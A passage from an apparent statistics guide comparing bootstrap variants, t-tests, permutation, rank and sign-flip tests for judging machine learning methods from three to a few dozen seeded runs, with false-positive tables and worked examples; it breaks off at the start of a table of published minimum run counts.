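Some improved bootstrap methods greatly reduce the false positive rate with five runs, but none gives a usable test with three paired runs. The ones that help most make the interval longer. The best-known ones leave it about as short as before and correct for skewness, which causes little trouble when the two machine learning methods being compared have the same score distribution.

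| Method | What it changes | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile interval | Nothing | 25% | 16% |
| Basic interval | Reflects the interval around the observed mean | 25% | 16% |
| BCa | Shifts the percentiles for bias and skewness | 25% or more | 16% or more |
| Expanded percentile | Moves the percentiles further into the tails | 25% | 8% |
| Resampling n − 1 values | Makes resample means vary more | 25% | 12% |
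| Smoothed bootstrap | Adds random noise to each drawn score | 19% | 12% |
| Double bootstrap | Sets the level with a second round of resampling | 25% | 6% |
| Bootstrap-t | Resamples the mean divided by its standard error | 0% (the interval is infinite) | about 5% |

*Approximate false positive rates at a nominal 5% for n paired runs with normally distributed differences.*

### The basic interval

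The basic interval, which Hesterberg calls the reverse percentile interval, uses the resamples to estimate the error of the observed mean. If resample means reach up to 3 points above the observed mean, then the observed mean may be up to 3 points above the true one, so the interval extends 3 points down. With q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅ for the ends of the percentile interval, the basic interval runs from

2x̄ − q₉₇.₅ to 2x̄ − q₂.₅.

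Totty, Molyneux and Fuentes (2021), in *The Importance of Discussing Assumptions when Teaching Bootstrapping*, point out that this reasoning requires the error to have the same distribution whatever the true value is. They also note that the basic interval can include impossible values. If three runs have accuracies of 90%, 99% and 99%, the percentile interval is 90% to 99% and the basic interval is 93% to 102%.

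The basic interval is the percentile interval reflected about the sample mean, so the two have the same length. Hesterberg finds that they also have the same coverage on normal data. The basic interval can extend beyond the range of the data, so it can include zero even when all the paired differences have the same sign. For example, differences of 1, 2 and 9 give an interval from −1 to 7. It can also exclude zero when the signs differ, as with differences of −1, 8 and 8, which give an interval from 2 to 11. On normal data these two cases are equally likely, so the false positive rate with three pairs is still 25%.

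With skewed data the basic interval is worse than the percentile interval, because the reflection makes it longer on the wrong side.

### BCa

The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resample means with the levels

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ ± 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ ± 1.96))),

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a value. The minus signs give the lower end and the plus signs the upper.

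The bias term z₀ depends on the share of resample means below the observed mean, and is zero if that share is exactly half. The acceleration a reflects how the standard error changes with the true mean. For a mean, it comes from the skewness of the sample:

a = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)³ / (6 × [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]^(3/2)).

If both of BCa's correction terms are zero, the formula returns the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. So on symmetric data BCa doesn't correct the narrowness bias or the missing t multiplier. On normal data the right value of both terms is zero, so estimating them only moves the ends of the interval at random.

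A few runs also cannot reveal much skewness. The estimated acceleration a is at most (n − 2)/(6√(n(n − 1))), which it reaches when all the scores but one are equal. This maximum is 0.07 for three runs, 0.11 for five and 0.14 for ten. The correct acceleration for the mean of five values from an exponential distribution is 0.15, so no sample of five could produce a large enough correction.

The bias term has a separate problem with three runs. In 6 of the 27 possible resamples, each score appears once, so the resample mean equals the observed mean. The version of BCa that Owen describes counts only resample means strictly below the observed one. For the scores 70, 72 and 74, drawing 72 three times also gives a tie, so 7 resample means tie with the observed mean and 10 fall below it. The bias term is then −0.33 and the interval runs from 70 to 73.3, although the scores are symmetric and the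 bias term should be zero. Counting half of the ties as below the observed mean avoids this.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty*, Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024) reviewed decades of simulation studies and found that BCa is recommended most often, mostly on theoretical grounds, although some of the researchers warn against it for small samples. In Owen's small-sample tests, BCa's coverage was often far below the nominal level. André and colleagues found that the t interval's advantage over BCa was significant for all nine of their segmentation scores with 10 test cases, but only for some with 25 or 50. For short tests with pass-or-fail items, Anglin found that the percentile bootstrap with one added pass and one added failure gave better coverage and shorter intervals than BCa.

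### The expanded percentile interval

Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval deals with the narrowness directly. It keeps the ordinary resamples but chooses percentiles further out in the tails, so that for normal data the ends land where those of the t interval would. The resample means have a standard deviation of σ̂/√n, and the t interval extends t × s/√n on each side. Dividing one by the other gives the number of bootstrap standard errors to go out, √(n/(n − 1)) × t, so the tail level on each side is

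Φ(−√(n/(n − 1)) × t).

The expanded percentile interval widens the usual 95% bootstrap interval by changing the share of resampled values cut off at each end from 2.5% to 1.6% for 20 runs, 0.86% for ten and 0.10% for five. At the 0.10% level, only about ten of 10,000 random resamples would give values beyond each end, so with five runs it is better to enumerate all 3,125 possible resamples.

Five values are barely enough for this correction. The lowest possible resample mean comes from drawing the lowest value five times, which has a probability of 0.03%. The next lowest comes from drawing the lowest value four times and the second-lowest once, which has a probability of 0.16%. The 0.10% point therefore always falls on that second mean, and the upper end of the interval is set the same way. For five paired differences from a normal distribution, the resulting interval excludes zero 7.9% of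 the time, about half the rate of the ordinary percentile interval.

With three values, the formula gives a tail level of about one in 15 million, but only 27 resamples are possible. The interval therefore runs from the lowest score to the highest, as it did before the correction. The endpoints of BCa and expanded percentile intervals also come from the resample means, so the sign-based floor applies to them too.

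The expanded interval works better for two separate groups. With n runs per method, the appropriate t multiplier has 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom, so the tail level for five runs per method is 0.5%. For methods A and B from the first example, the expanded interval runs from about −0.5 to 7.6, which is close to the t interval and includes zero. With three runs per method, it excludes zero only when every score of one method is higher than every score of the other. If the methods are identical, this happens 10% of the time, whereas the ordinary percentile interval excludes zero about 18% of the time.

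### Making the resamples vary more

An analyst can change the resampling instead of the percentiles. Drawing n − 1 values from each group instead of n gives the resample mean a standard error of σ̂/√(n − 1), which equals the usual s/√n. Another way is to leave out one randomly chosen score and draw n values from the rest.

The smoothed bootstrap adds a small random number to every drawn score. Noise with a standard deviation of s/√n raises the variance of a drawn score from s²(n − 1)/n to s², which also removes the narrowness bias. The resample means can then fall outside the range of the data, so the sign-based floor no longer applies. Hesterberg notes that smoothing is uncommon.

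None of these changes replaces the normal multiplier, 1.96, with the larger t multiplier. On normal data, the resulting interval is roughly x̄ ± 1.96 × s/√n, which gives false positive rates of about 12% for five paired runs and 8% for ten. For three paired runs, smoothing lowers the rate from 25% to about 19%. Drawing n − 1 values leaves it at 25%, because both draws are still the lowest of the three scores in 11% of the resamples.

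The same change works much better in a benchmark suite, where the narrowness bias causes almost all the remaining error. With three runs on each of 26 equally noisy tasks, drawing two scores per task instead of three raises the coverage of the interval for the mean score from about 88% to 94%. The correction isn't exact for the interquartile mean, which trims a different set of scores when fewer are drawn.

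### The bootstrap-t

The bootstrap-t interval estimates the multiplier from the data instead of taking it from the normal curve or a t table. For each resample, one computes

t* = (x̄* − x̄)/SE*,

where SE* is the standard error calculated from that resample alone. The interval then runs from

x̄ − t*₉₇.₅ × SE to x̄ − t*₂.₅ × SE,

where SE comes from the original scores. The upper percentile of t* determines the lower end of the interval, and vice versa.

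The bootstrap-t interval corrects all three faults of the percentile interval. The standard error varies from one resample to the next, as it does between real experiments, so the distribution of t* has heavy tails without the use of a t table. The narrowness bias affects the numerator and denominator alike and cancels. Skewness in the data makes the distribution of t* skewed too.

Hesterberg illustrates the skewness correction with 1,664 repair times from the phone company Verizon, most of them short and a few very long. Their mean is 8.4 hours, and the 95% intervals extend by these amounts:

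| Interval | Hours below the mean | Hours above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Basic | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Percentile | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Bootstrap-t | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The interval has to extend further up, toward the outliers, because when a sample misses some of the rare long repairs, its mean and standard error are both too low.

Hesterberg compared the methods on simulated data, with 10,000 samples at most sizes and 10,000 resamples per interval. On normal data, the bootstrap-t was about as accurate as the t interval even with very few values, while the percentile and basic intervals did poorly. Exponential data were harder, and every interval missed too often because its upper end was too low. To measure how much data each method needs, he asked when the miss rate on each side would be within a tenth of the intended 2.5%:

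| Interval | Sample size needed, exponential data |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap-t | 101 |
| Percentile | 2,383 |
| Ordinary t | 4,815 |
| t with the bootstrap standard error | 5,063 |
| Basic | more than 8,000 |

Below 35 values, the percentile and ordinary t intervals swap places in the ranking. The sample sizes in the table are for one mean, with a strict requirement on each side separately. They are larger than a comparison of two similar methods needs, because equal skewness in the two groups cancels in the difference. The table's ranking is therefore more useful than its sample sizes.

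With three runs, the bootstrap-t fails because its 95% interval covers the entire number line. In 3 of the 27 possible resamples (11%), all the values are the same, so the standard error is zero and t* is infinite. It is minus infinity if the repeated score is below the mean and plus infinity if it is above. Unless all three scores are equal, at least one lies on each side of the mean, and each has a 3.7% chance of filling the whole resample. Since the interval cuts off only 2.5% of the t* values in each tail, both of its endpoints are infinite.

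Discarding the infinite values makes the interval finite but not sensible. For scores of 70, 71 and 75, it runs from 70.1 to 79.6, whereas the t interval runs from 65.4 to 78.6. The upper side is long because resamples such as 70, 70, 71 have a tiny standard error, which reflects how close two of the original scores are. If those two scores were even closer, the upper end would be higher.

With n distinct values, the chance of a constant resample is n^(1−n). This drops to 1.6% for four values and 0.2% for five, so the interval is finite with four or more. Repeated scores raise the chance. In the robot study described earlier, the three seeds succeeded on the spill task 50, 33 and 33 times, and a third of the resamples are constant. Owen found infinite intervals with as many as 19 values when the data were small counts. With two separate groups, the standard error is zero only if both resamples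 are constant. With three distinct scores in each group, this happens 1.2% of the time, so the interval for the difference is finite.

Even when the bootstrap-t interval is finite, it can be very long. Owen describes a tradeoff between the two leading methods. The bootstrap-t covers well, but its intervals are long and their lengths erratic, while BCa intervals are shorter but often miss the true value. He notes that statisticians have not agreed on how much extra length is worth one more percentage point of coverage.

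His own proposal gives every score a random positive weight, drawn from a Beta(1/2, 3/2) distribution, instead of a whole number of copies. Many weights are close to zero but none is zero, so the standard error of a reweighted sample is zero only when all the original scores are equal. In his tests, this version generally came closer to the nominal coverage than BCa and gave shorter intervals than the ordinary bootstrap-t. He doesn't expect any method to give good results when there are only two values.

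For a mean, a simple formula gives the standard error for each resample. For other statistics, the analyst may have to bootstrap each resample to get it. For a typical case, Totty and colleagues count 25 extra resamples for each of 999, or nearly 25,000 in total. They also cite Efron and Tibshirani's warning that a few outliers can strongly affect the result.

### The double bootstrap

The double bootstrap estimates the coverage error and corrects for it. The analyst treats each resample as the data and the observed mean as the true value. The analyst then draws new resamples from each one to compute a percentile interval, and counts how often these intervals contain the observed mean. If only 88% of the nominal 95% intervals contain it, the analyst raises the nominal level until 95% of them do, and uses that higher level for the interval computed from the original data.

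Zrimšek and Štrumbelj recommend the double bootstrap. It performed best overall in their simulations of six statistics, including the mean, with samples of 4 to 256 values. Only seven of the earlier studies they reviewed included it, and in each it did at least as well as the other bootstrap methods. One of those studies used samples of 5 to 25 values and found it at least as good as the standard method, except with five. *Double-bootstrap methods that use a single double-bootstrap simulation* (2014) compared versions of the method on samples of 20 and 40. The full double bootstrap had more accurate coverage than both the single bootstrap and a shortcut with only one second-round resample per first-round resample.

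With very few values, the correction has no solution. Suppose that two of five scores are below their mean and three are above it. A resample that draws only from one side gives a percentile interval that misses the mean at any level. This happens 8.8% of the time, so at most 91.2% of the resampled intervals can contain the mean, and other splits lower this limit. The level therefore rises to 100%, and the interval becomes the full range of the scores. With five paired runs, the false positive rate is then 6.25%, close to the target, but the test only checks whether all five differences have the same sign. With three runs, at most 67% of the resampled intervals can contain the mean, and the false positive rate stays at 25%.

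Four values, the smallest sample size that Zrimšek and Štrumbelj simulated, are also too few. A double bootstrap that adjusts the level of a percentile interval was the best method overall, but with four normal values it can't cover the true mean more than 87.5% of the time.

### Resampling as if the methods were equal

A test can also resample from data built to satisfy the null hypothesis. The p-value is then the share of resampled differences at least as large as the observed one. With few runs, the two common ways to build such data give tests with very different error rates.

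The first is to shift the groups to a common mean. Methods A and B had means of 73.0 and 69.4, so the analyst subtracts 1.8 from every A score, adds 1.8 to every B score, and resamples within each group. The shift doesn't change the spread of the scores, so the differences still have a standard error of 1.59, and the observed difference of 3.6 gives a p-value of about 0.02. Hesterberg points out that this test is equivalent to checking whether the basic interval excludes the null value, so it has the basic interval's false positive rate, about 12% for two groups of five. Shifting can also create impossible data, such as an accuracy above 100%.

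The second is to pool all 2n scores and draw both groups from the pool. If the two group means are far apart, the pool is more spread out than either group. Its variance is the average variance within the groups plus a quarter of the squared difference:

(7.6 + 5.04)/2 + 3.6²/4 = 9.56.

The standard error of the difference is then 1.96 instead of 1.59, and the p-value is about 0.07, close to the t-test's 0.08.

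For normal data, this extra spread nearly makes up for the missing t multiplier. When the resampled differences are close to normally distributed, the false positive rate is about 5.6% with either three or five runs per method, though the calculation is rougher for three because the pool has only six scores. Pooling assumes that two equally good methods also have the same spread and shape of scores, and it doesn't apply to paired runs.

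Hesterberg considers the permutation test more accurate than the pooled bootstrap. If the data contain three outliers, every reassignment in a permutation test contains the same three, but the number of outliers varies between pooled resamples. This adds variation unrelated to which method produced which score.

He also describes bootstrap tilting, a better alternative to shifting that keeps the observed scores and changes their probabilities until their weighted mean equals the null value. If the paired differences are all positive, no set of probabilities gives a mean of zero, so tilting can't avoid the sign-based floor either.

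### A protocol for three seeds

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for papers that report small improvements from a few seeds. The analyst trains both methods with the same seeds and computes the difference for each seed. An improvement counts as significant only if the BCa interval lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives p < 0.05. The sign-flip test compares the observed mean difference with the means obtained by randomly reversing the signs of the differences.

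Du tested the protocol with three seeds on two image datasets and a set of news headlines. The experiments compared a baseline with itself and with variants that included changes such as label smoothing, a common training technique expected to raise accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points. The BCa interval excluded zero in five of the six comparisons with a changed method. The sign-flip p-value was never below 0.24, so no comparison met the protocol's criterion for an improvement.

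With three seeds, the sign-flip test could not have reached significance on any data. Three differences have only eight sign patterns, and the observed pattern and its mirror image always count toward the p-value because their means are equally far from zero. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/8, or 0.25. The values of 0.24 are slightly lower because the patterns were drawn at random. Du expects the rule to detect moderate improvements from five seeds, but the smallest p-value with five is 0.0625, which is still too high. The rule needs at least six seeds, and with six, all the differences must be positive.

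The experiments did not measure a false positive rate. When the baseline and the "new" method were the same program run with the same seeds, every difference between their scores was zero. With three seeds, the false positive rate and the power must both be zero.

Du also concludes that ordinary t-tests overstate the evidence for small gains. Welch's test on three separate runs per method gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 for the two changes on news headlines. But Du had chosen those changes because they were likely to help, so the low p-values may reflect real gains. Testing whether t-tests overstate the evidence requires comparing two copies of the same method run with different seeds, as Colas and colleagues did in their split-run experiment.

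### A cheaper bootstrap-t

*Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* proposes a bootstrap-t for statistics that have no standard error formula. The usual approach needs many second-level resamples for each resample, to estimate its standard error accurately. The new method uses only a few, typically five, and accepts a very rough estimate. For each resample with estimate θ*, it computes

S* = √((1/B) × Σ(θ** − θ*)²),

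where the θ** are the estimates from its B second-level resamples. It then takes the 95th percentile of |θ* − θ̂|/S* as the multiplier, where θ̂ is the estimate from the original data. The interval extends on each side by this multiplier times a similar rough scale, computed from five new resamples of the original data.

Noise in the scale doesn't ruin the coverage, because the multiplier is computed from scales that are just as noisy. In large samples, the ratio follows a t distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of second-level resamples, not the number of data points. With the recommended settings of 39 resamples and five second-level resamples each, the procedure calculates the statistic 240 times. As samples grow, its coverage error shrinks as fast as that of the full bootstrap-t with symmetric intervals.

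The study used six simulated examples, with samples of 10 to 400 values and up to 100,000 repetitions per setting. The new intervals usually had coverage closer to 95% than the percentile and basic intervals, but they were longer. In one skewed example with samples of 10 to 50 values, the older methods' coverage was well below 95% at 10 and 20 values, while the new method's was close to 95% by 30.

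The smallest sample in any of these simulations was 10, so they provide no evidence about three or five runs. The method would also have the bootstrap-t's problem with constant resamples, since every second-level resample of a constant resample is identical and S* is zero. The procedure redraws a resample when its scale is close to zero. This rarely mattered in the study's simulations with two or more second-level resamples, but with three runs it would discard at least 11% of the resamples, which amounts to dropping the infinite values.

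The reduction in computation is also irrelevant for most comparisons of training methods. The mean of a few scores has a standard error formula, and recalculating an aggregate such as the interquartile mean takes almost no time. The method would save much time only if each resample required something slow, such as retraining a model on a resampled dataset.

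## Do t-tests, rank tests and permutation tests do better?

These tests mostly do better than the bootstrap. The bootstrap test found a significant difference in the ten scores from methods A and B, but Welch's t-test, the Mann-Whitney rank test and an exact permutation test all give p-values between 0.08 and 0.09. The t-test allows for the small number of runs by assuming roughly normal scores. The other two count how many ways of dividing the same ten scores between the methods would give a difference at least as large. With three runs per method, these two tests can never give a significant result at the 5% level. All of these tests can also reject the null hypothesis too often when the two methods' scores have differently shaped distributions.

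### Welch's t-test

Welch's 1947 version of the t-test lets the two methods have different spreads. It divides the difference in means by its estimated standard error,

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

and compares the result with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the data:

(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)].

For methods A and B, the standard error is 1.78, as in the ordinary t-test, and t is 3.6/1.78, or about 2.03. The degrees of freedom are 7.7 instead of 8, so the interval is again about −0.5 to 7.7 and the p-value about 0.08.

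With equal numbers of runs, Student's and Welch's t-tests always have the same t. Their results differ when one method's scores vary much more than the other's, because Welch's degrees of freedom then fall. With five runs per method, they fall toward 4, and the multiplier for a 95% interval rises toward 2.78. A chance difference between the two sample variances also lowers the degrees of freedom, so Welch's test is somewhat too cautious with very few runs.

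Colas and colleagues compared six tests in the simulations described earlier and found the two t-tests the most robust. Welch's test always had a slightly lower false positive rate than the other t-test, but its rate still reached about 10% with skewed scores, and it exceeded 5% with fewer than ten runs when one distribution had two peaks. They recommend Welch's test, with a stricter significance level such as 1% when the shape of the score distribution is in doubt.

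### The exact permutation test

If methods A and B produce the same distribution of scores, every division of the ten scores into two groups of five is equally likely. The permutation test computes the difference in means for each of the 252 divisions. Its p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

Method B's scores add up to 347. Of the 252 possible groups of five scores, 11 have a total of 347 or less and, by symmetry, 11 have a total at least as high as method A's 365. The two-sided p-value is therefore 22/252 = 0.087.

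The permutation test needs no normal curve or multiplier. When the two distributions are the same, the probability of getting p ≤ 0.05 is at most 5% for any number of runs. But the observed division of the scores and its mirror image always count, so the smallest possible p is 2 divided by the number of divisions, or 0.10 with three runs per method and 0.029 with four. The test gives this minimum when every score of one method is above every score of the other, and it equals the probability of that happening by chance. The bootstrap test calls the difference significant in that case, so its false positive rate is at least as high as this probability.

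### Why one simulation found too many rejections

Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per method because theirs had a high false positive rate in small samples. An exact test could not have had such a rate. With two runs per method, there are only six ways to divide the four runs between the methods, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/6 and an exact test can never reject at the 5% level. Yet their tables show their test rejecting at least 30% of the time.

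The numbers fit a test that counts only divisions more extreme than the observed one. Such a test gives p = 0 whenever all of one method's scores are higher than all of the other's. If the methods are identical, this happens one time in three with two runs per method and one time in ten with three.

When there is a real difference, one can calculate how often the scores separate completely in favor of the better method, and compare that with the tables:

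| True difference, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation, two runs (calculated) | 29.9% | 46.3% | 77.5% |
| Permutation test, two runs | 30.0% | 46.1% | 78.7% |
| Complete separation, three runs (calculated) | 12.7% | 26.0% | 62.4% |
| Permutation test, three runs | 12.2% | 25.1% | 59.3% |
| Ranked t-test, three runs | 12.8% | 25.8% | 62.6% |

*Rejection rates reported by Colas and colleagues for normal scores, next to the calculated probabilities.*

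The last row is a check on the calculation. With three runs, the ranked t-test, described below, also rejects only when the scores separate completely.

The rule printed in the paper rejects when more than 95% of the reassigned differences fall below the observed one. With two runs, at most four of the six divisions are strictly below it, so this rule would never reject. The program behind the tables probably counted equal differences as below, because a permutation test that counted ties correctly could not have produced the numbers in them.

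The mistake matters most with very few runs:

| Runs per method | Divisions | Smallest p-value | False positive rate, ties counted | False positive rate, ties ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 5.0% | 5.2% |

*Exact permutation test at a nominal 5%, for two identical methods whose scores are all different.*

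The advice to avoid the test below ten runs therefore seems to apply to that implementation. A correct implementation does not reject too often when the two distributions are equal, but it has no power with two or three runs.

Ties are also more common in real scores than in simulated ones, because researchers often report rounded numbers. For methods A and B, 10 of the 22 divisions that count toward the p-value give a difference of exactly 3.6. Ignoring them would give p = 12/252 = 0.048 and make the result significant.

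*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) describes a related mistake in much genomics software. With larger samples there are too many divisions to list, so programs draw m random reassignments and count the number b that are at least as extreme as the observed result. Many then report b/m as the p-value. This is an unbiased estimate of the true p-value, but it can fall below 5% by luck when the true value is above 5%, so the test rejects too often. The false positive rate is 9.5% with 20 random reassignments and 5.1% with 1,000.

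The correct formula for the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of random reassignments and b is the number with a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Adding 1 to each counts the observed data as one of the reassignments. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 study of language models, uses this formula with 10,000 draws for its permutation tests, so its p-values cannot go below about 0.0001. With five runs per method, random draws are unnecessary because a computer can instantly list all 252 ways to split the ten runs between the two methods.

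### Rank tests

The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, replaces each score by its rank among all the scores and compares the two groups' ranks. Its exact form is a permutation test on ranks. For methods A and B, with tied scores given their average rank, 22 of the 252 divisions are again at least as extreme as the observed one, so p is 0.087. Like the permutation test, the Mann-Whitney test cannot reject with three runs per method.

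The ranked t-test applies an ordinary t-test to the ranks, but the t distribution describes ranks badly with so few runs. When the two methods are identical, the test never rejects with two runs each and rejects 10% of the time with three.

Colas and colleagues found that rank tests are unreliable when the two distributions differ in shape, although textbooks often recommend these tests when scores aren't normal or the sample is small. When they compared a normal distribution with a lognormal one, both rank tests had very high false positive rates, which rose as they added runs. When both distributions had two peaks and one was twice as spread out as the other, the rates stayed above 10% at every sample size. They attribute the first result to the lognormal distribution's long tail, because scores from the tail rank above all of the other method's scores and a larger sample contains more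 of them.

More generally, the Wilcoxon statistic tests whether a score from one method is equally likely to be above or below a score from the other (Chung and Romano, 2013, *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*). Two distributions can have the same median without meeting that condition. For example, if a standard lognormal distribution is scaled to the standard deviation of a normal one and shifted to the same median, a score from the lognormal will be higher than a score from the normal about 56% of the time. A rank test correctly detects this difference, and does so more often with more runs, but its rejection doesn't show that the medians or means differ.

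Rank tests have an advantage when both methods' scores have the same long-tailed shape, because ranks limit the influence of extreme values. With 20 runs from each of two such distributions and a true difference of half a standard deviation, the Mann-Whitney test detected the difference 63% of the time and Welch's test 40%. But the score distributions of two training methods often differ in shape, and a few runs aren't enough to tell whether they do.

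### Equal distributions or equal means?

The permutation test's guarantee also depends on its null hypothesis, which the documentation of the Python library SciPy gives as all observations coming from the same distribution. Researchers usually want to know whether the two means are equal, but the guarantee doesn't cover methods with equal means and different spreads.

Chung and Romano worked out what happens in large samples. Reassigning the scores mixes the two groups, and as a result the test in effect divides each method's variance by the other method's number of runs. It behaves as if the variance of the difference were

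σ_A²/n_B + σ_B²/n_A

when it is really

σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B.

The two expressions are equal if the methods have the same number of runs or the same spread. Otherwise, the error can be large. Suppose a new method has five runs and a standard deviation of 2, while an established baseline has 20 runs and a standard deviation of 1. The true variance of the difference is 0.85, but the test behaves as if it were 0.40. The large-sample formula then gives a false positive rate of about 18%. If the standard deviations are swapped, the rate falls to about 0.4%, and the test misses most real differences.

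The remedy is to studentize the test by computing Welch's t for every reassignment instead of the difference in means. Arnold Janssen proved that this gives the correct false positive rate for means in large samples, even with unequal spreads. Chung and Romano extended the result to other statistics, including medians. The studentized test remains exact when the two distributions are equal.

Most comparisons of training methods use the same number of runs for each method, and in that case studentizing the permutation test doesn't change its p-value. Reassigning the scores doesn't change their total spread, so a division with a larger difference in means has less spread within its groups and therefore a larger t. Both versions of the test rank the 252 divisions in the same order.

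Studentizing also takes many runs to work. Chung and Romano simulated one-sided tests for a difference in medians at the 5% level, using two normal distributions with the same median and different spreads:

| Sample sizes | Plain permutation test | Studentized |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| 13 and 21 | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| 101 and 101 | 23.1% | 6.2% |
| 401 and 401 | 22.5% | 5.3% |

Equal sample sizes control the plain test's false positive rate when comparing means, but not when comparing medians. For medians, the rate is still above 20% with 401 values in each group.

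### Flipping the signs of paired differences

The sign-flip test from Du's protocol is the permutation test's counterpart for paired runs. If the two methods are interchangeable, each paired difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The exact p-value for n pairs is therefore the share of the 2ⁿ sign patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Ronald Fisher introduced the test in 1935. *Multiple testing* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes how he applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of cross-fertilized and self-fertilized maize plants. The full data had 15 pairs, which give 32,768 sign patterns.

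The smallest possible p-value with n pairs is 2/2ⁿ, or 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so the test needs at least six seeds to reach significance at the 5% level.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared two ways of training a language model with three paired seeds, and the differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. Because all three are positive, the improvement would be significant under the bootstrap test. It is not significant under the paired t-test (p ≈ 0.16) or the sign-flip test reported in the paper (p = 0.25). The paper also reports a t interval from −0.023 to 0.069, which includes zero.

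Unlike the sign-flip test, the t-test could have found a significant difference with three seeds. If the third difference had been 0.031 instead of 0.002, the t-test's p-value would have been about 0.001, while the sign-flip p-value would still have been 0.25. The t-test can do this because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which three values are too few to confirm.

Testing several hypotheses at once raises the number of seeds needed. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of k p-values by k, the next smallest by k − 1, and so on, to keep the chance of any false positive among the k tests below 5%. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), a study of how a network's weights change during training, used five seeds and seven tests. In two of the comparisons, all five differences had the same sign, the strongest result five seeds can give, but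 the p-value for each rose from 0.0625 to 0.44 after the correction.

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models to search for evidence and made six main comparisons with eight paired seeds. The smallest p-value possible with eight seeds is 0.0078, or 0.047 after multiplying by six to correct for the six comparisons, so eight is the fewest seeds with which all six could pass at the 0.05 level. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) ran the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a version of the sign-flip test that uses ranks, on seven matched seeds. The smallest p-value possible with seven seeds is 0.016. One of the paper's groups of tests contains 24 comparisons, and a Holm correction over that group would need a smallest p-value of 0.002 or less, which takes ten seeds.

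The sign-flip test's null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, which is a stronger assumption than a mean of zero. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) proves that the test is exact under this condition, and explains that it holds when the two methods are exchangeable within each pair. *Topological Dynamics* points out that a paired design alone doesn't guarantee symmetry.

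Suppose a new method beats the baseline by about 1 point on 80% of seeds and loses by about 4 points on the other 20%, so the mean difference is zero. With six seeds, there is a 26% chance that the new method never collapses. All six differences are then positive, and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.031, so its false positive rate at the 5% level is at least 26%. The t-test and the bootstrap fail here too, as in the earlier example of rare collapses. *Bootstrapping and permuting paired t-test type statistics* (Konietschke and Pauly, 2013) shows that studentized permutation and bootstrap tests for paired data are valid in large samples even when the two members of a pair have differently shaped distributions, but this offers little protection with six seeds.

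### When a shared seed helps

How much pairing by seed helps depends on the correlation ρ between the two methods' scores across seeds. If both methods' scores have standard deviation σ, the variance of the mean difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

compared with 2σ²/n for unrelated runs. Because the t multiplier is larger for paired runs, the paired t interval for normal scores is shorter on average only if ρ is above roughly 0.5 with three pairs, 0.3 with five and 0.1 with ten.

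The correlation has to come from randomness that affects both runs in a similar way, such as a shared data split or shared initial weights. Meng and colleagues matched the initial weights and the order of the training data across methods.

Giving two programs the same seed number does not guarantee that their runs are well matched. If one method draws an extra random number early on, for example to add noise to an action, every later number serves a different purpose in the two programs. In reinforcement learning, two agents that start out identical also soon act differently and then train on different experience. Colas and colleagues treat the runs of different reinforcement learning algorithms as unpaired.

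Two runs may score differently even when they share all of their inputs. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with random rewards to train two versions of one language model, one from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later. In each of 16 pairs, both versions learned from identical stored responses and rewards, and the weights that training adjusted started from the same values. With one set of responses, the earlier version started at 2.5% accuracy and never finished above 9.5%. The later version started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points on average, but one run reached 80%.

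The later version's results varied much more than the earlier version's, so subtracting one from the other could cancel little of the variation. Pairing was still useful because it ruled out differences in the responses or rewards as an explanation for the gap between the versions.

Pairing unrelated runs does little harm, because the paired t-test loses only some power and keeps its false positive rate for normal scores. Using the unpaired test on positively correlated runs also loses power, because it overestimates the variance of the difference. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false positive rate, so researchers should choose the test before seeing the results. A few pairs also give a poor estimate of the correlation. Across five pairs of unrelated normal scores, the observed correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it will often look strong by chance.

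## How many runs are enough?

On one task, the bootstrap test's false positive rate is within about 1.5 percentage points of the stated 5% with 20 runs per method, and within about half a point with 50. Averaging over many tasks reduces the number of runs needed, and making many comparisons increases it. Even a test with an accurate false positive rate needs about 17 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the standard deviation between runs.

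### The published minimums

Recommendations for reinforcement learning range from 10 to 100 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) suggests at least 15 runs of each algorithm, and more if the intervals are wide or overlap.

| Recommendation | Minimum per method | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 10 runs per task | One aggregate score over 26 Atari games |
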